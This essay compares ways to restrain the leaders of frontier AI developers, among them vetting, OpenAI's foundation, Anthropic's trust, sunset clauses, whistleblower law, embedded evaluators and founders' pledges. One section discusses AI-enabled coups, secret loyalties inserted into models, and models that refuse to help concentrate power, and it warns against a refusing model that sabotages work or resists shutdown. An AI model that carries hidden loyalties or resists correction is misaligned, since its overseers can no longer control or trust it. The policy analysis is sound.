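If particular leaders are part of the cause, one remedy is to choose better leaders and another is to limit what any leader can do. Banking supervisors have long experience with the first, while AI developers have mostly tried the second. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had every legal power it needed, but investors and staff reversed the decision within five days. Either remedy may be of little use if it would have failed in the same way.

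### Vetting the people in charge

In Britain, a bank can't appoint a chief executive until regulators have approved the candidate as "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. Among other things, they ask whether the candidate has been dismissed from a position of trust. Anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank must pass a similar check.

Requiring regulators to approve senior bankers did little on its own to keep out unsuitable people. In 2010 regulators let Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, chair the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank disclosed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall. After the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers mostly escaped punishment by saying that they hadn't known what was going on or that a committee had made the decision.

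Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager at a bank now has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose reckless decision makes a bank fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

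Nobody knows how much misconduct the regime has prevented. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had improved individual behaviour. But the authority was judging its own rules by asking firms it supervises. Britain also tightened rules on capital and bonuses in those years, which makes the regime's effect hard to isolate.

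Penalties have been rare and fairly mild. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had recruited. They didn't find him unfit for the job, and he kept it for three more years.

The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws don't give a regulator any say in who runs a frontier developer. The nearest proposals are about accountability. A private member's bill in the House of Lords would make businesses that develop or use AI appoint a responsible officer. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets prosecutors charge senior managers of online platforms in some cases where their company withholds information from the regulator.

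Even good vetting would leave much of the risk in place. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 candidates would abuse the job, and that vetting catches 60% of them but also rejects 5% of the others. It would reject 12 dangerous candidates and 49 harmless ones. Eight of the 939 approved candidates would still be dangerous, so the risk would fall from 2% to about 0.9%.

A vetting rule might have withstood the pressure to reinstate Altman in 2023, because investors and staff can't overrule a regulator. He would have needed new approval to return, and his dismissal would have counted as evidence in that decision. If the rule had also covered the head of AI research at Microsoft, the staff's threat to follow him there would have been weaker.

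However, such a veto would be dangerous. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic over a contract dispute, and a president who could decide who was fit to run each developer would have power over all of them. The regulator would have to be independent of the president, which is hard to guarantee in the United States.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI relies on its non-profit foundation to restrain its leaders. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI accepted several conditions. Besides the foundation's control of board appointments, the main ones are:

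- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns
- a safety committee of the foundation can demand changes to a model or stop its release
- the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance

The foundation is still vulnerable to the same pressure as the old board. It could dismiss Altman, but employees could again threaten to leave. They may have more to lose now, because the restructuring replaced their capped share of profits with ordinary shares. The foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so a boardroom fight would also damage its endowment.

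The attorneys general add a real check on OpenAI's leaders. Employees can't replace them, and they could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises, though they couldn't make anyone stay at the company. They could also agree to weaker terms. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that if OpenAI's structure put off investors, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. He also notes that nearly every foundation director sits on the company's board.

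The safety committee's power to stop a release is the most promising check on a leader's power, because it can be used without anyone losing their job. Seven hundred people threatened to resign over Altman's dismissal, but it's hard to imagine as many doing so over a two-month delay to a model.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, has less power over the company than the foundation has over OpenAI. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its original rules let a large enough majority of shareholders override it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the required majority would increase over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

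People disagree about whether that override was a flaw. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the override makes the trust workable, since trustees who know they can lose their power will avoid going too far.

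Ben & Jerry's is a warning example. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

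Unilever had no agreed procedure for overriding those directors, and OpenAI's investors had none for overriding its board in 2023, yet both got what they wanted. So I think leaving out an override isn't enough to protect the guardians of a company's mission. But if trustees give way whenever investors object, they protect the mission only when that requires little sacrifice.

Anthropic changed the arrangement before its listing. The trust's special share now has no expiry date, and according to Lichtenberg, four of the trust's five seats are filled. Their holders are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

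If he is right, the trust could fare worse than OpenAI's old board in a similar crisis. OpenAI's staff had no vote and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff could legally overrule the trust by voting with the founders. But this is one blogger's reading of a complicated document. He also doesn't think the trust is powerless, since he expects it to run the company once enough founders have left.

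### An expiry date for extra votes

No outside shareholder can outvote Musk or Zuckerberg while their shares carry extra votes. A sunset clause makes the extra votes expire after a fixed time or after an event such as the founder leaving or selling most of his shares. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require sunsets within seven years of listing, but neither did. Britain had a five-year limit for some listings from 2021 but dropped it for founders in 2024 to attract more companies.

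Investors have little reason to insist on a sunset at the start. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But the advantage may not last. The finance researchers Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that these companies start with higher valuations than similar ones and lose that advantage within about six to nine years, which is an argument for letting the extra votes expire then.

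Anthropic has a sunset that depends on events. The founders' special share loses its power if fewer than three of the seven remain in the entity that holds it for 90 days. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that a 450-day transition follows, so the whole process takes about 18 months. Five founders have to leave before it can begin. If each leaves independently at a rate of h a year, the average wait is

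(1 ÷ h) × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3)

At 5% a year, that is about 22 years, or three times the investors' proposed limit. All seven have stayed for more than five years, so 5% isn't obviously too low.

Until then, four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't, it follows the way public shareholders vote. That limits Amodei more than SpaceX's rules limit Musk, but co-founders who have worked with him for years aren't much of a check on him. Once the share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, so public shareholders still won't be able to replace the board in a single election.

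A sunset on extra voting rights wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because nobody at OpenAI had extra votes. A sunset also gives more power to ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI's investors, their closest equivalent, wanted Altman back. Shareholders will generally remove a leader who loses their money, but they have much less reason to remove one whose abuse of power is profitable.

### What selling shares to the public has changed

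The 2026 stock market listings did not change who controls the companies. Anthropic told buyers in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", and Musk kept control of SpaceX. The listings did give outsiders more information. For three years, critics had to guess at parts of the trust's rules. Anthropic's filing now describes the five classes of stock and who votes on what, and false statements in it carry legal penalties.

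The money may matter even more to a board under pressure. OpenAI's directors faced investors whose support the company needed. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its offering, according to The Tech Portal. That is almost twice the $69.8 billion it has to pay for purchases and leases within 12 months. If the staff stayed, its directors could hold out against angry investors for a long time.

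Employees' incentives have also changed. In 2023, Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of staff shares in doubt. Most of Anthropic's shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, after which its employees can sell on the open market. A boardroom fight could then lower the share price but couldn't stop employees from selling.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. The company said it might wait because some things were "likely easier as a private company", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. A listing could help its foundation in the same two ways. But everyone could also watch the share price fall within minutes of a dismissal, so the directors would feel the pressure sooner.

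### Protecting people who speak up

OpenAI's board got much of its information from the CEO it was supposed to supervise. Whistleblower protection gives directors and regulators another source. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on safety incidents when those employees report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. In the EU, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

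These laws can't help people who have signed away their right to speak or are afraid to use it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. But an employee with millions of dollars in shares may keep quiet even without a threat.

Quarterly reports from staff to OpenAI's board might have changed how the 2023 crisis began. The directors could have learned about a missing safety review without relying on Altman, and they could have dismissed him with evidence they could describe. Some of the 700 employees who signed the letter threatening to quit might then have hesitated, but they would still have stood to lose money.

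### Shared approval and AI that refuses

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups recommends, among other measures, spreading authority over the most powerful systems, much as the US Air Force requires two officers to launch a nuclear missile. A developer could require several people to approve any use of a model without its usual safeguards, or any change to what its next model will be loyal to.

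The number of approvers matters less than their independence. Suppose each of three people would approve an abuse with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if there is also a 20% chance that the chief executive has filled all three posts with loyalists who would approve the abuse, the overall risk rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 20%. Adding a fourth approver would barely reduce this risk, but letting the foundation or the trust appoint one of the three would reduce it a great deal.

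AI systems can also refuse to help a leader seize power. Forethought wants developers to prohibit helping with a coup in the documents that describe how a model should behave, and to train research models to reject attempts to insert secret loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already includes an instruction to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

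The main weakness is that whoever trains a model can train another one without the rule. Outside auditors would therefore need to inspect the training data and code as well as the finished model, and security would have to stop senior executives as well as hackers. When a model refuses, it should decline to help without sabotaging anything or trying to avoid being shut down, because a model that resists correction when it distrusts its developer's motives would be dangerous in a different way.

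Forethought's researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. They have more trust in protections that one person can't cancel, such as government oversight and terms of service enforced by technical means. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

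None of this would have changed the outcome in November 2023, because Altman's supporters didn't need AI and didn't break the law. The outcome might have been different if AI systems had already replaced most of the staff, because whoever controlled those systems would probably have won. That could have been a board trying to restrain its chief executive or, just as easily, a chief executive ignoring his board.

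### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the evaluators got company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. At that point, OpenAI had only promised access.

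METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluators with less access. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

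An earlier METR project shows why those terms matter. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had kept the right to censor that report, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded, "We redacted a lot". In his post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help others go faster. He also said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Readers can judge the new terms once METR publishes something Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

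Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's invitation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. And a legal right doesn't guarantee independence. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank, but the Fed denied this.

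Evaluators like these would have dealt with the old OpenAI board's worst problem. They could have told directors which versions of ChatGPT had passed a safety review, and staff might have believed them, since they had no board seats or shares to protect. The evaluators couldn't have stopped anyone from leaving for Microsoft, but directors who had known more a year earlier might have restrained Altman without dismissing him.

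### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The pledges therefore come to about $120 billion and would leave the founders with an average of just over $4 billion each.

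The gifts would not change the founders' control. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98% of his or her shares and keep the same say. But the pledge can change their motive. A founder who plans to give away 80 cents of every extra dollar has less reason to take risks for money. That founder still has just as much reason to want influence, and choosing who receives $120 billion is also a form of influence.

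Pledges like this usually depend on the giver's word. Under the Giving Pledge, billionaires have promised since 2010 to give away at least half of their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2025 that of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had kept that promise. It's too early to tell whether Anthropic's founders will do better, because they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

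Anthropic itself has made a firmer commitment by putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. With the founders' and employees' pledges, about 20% of the shares are meant for public benefit, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The founders' pledges cover about 8% of the shares, which suggests that employees have pledged roughly 7%.

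The founders' pledge would have done little in 2023, when most people who signed the letter were ordinary employees. Pledges by employees might have helped slightly, since someone who has promised shares to charity loses less personally when the price falls. However, thezvi says that employees' special votes at Anthropic depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged. If he is also right that those votes can help overrule the trust, the employees who pledged the most shares would have the most power to do so.

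On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its written pledge to pause, partly because of competition. If he broke this promise too, the four directors elected by the trust could dismiss him, but they would all have to agree if the other three directors, whom the founders choose, took his side.
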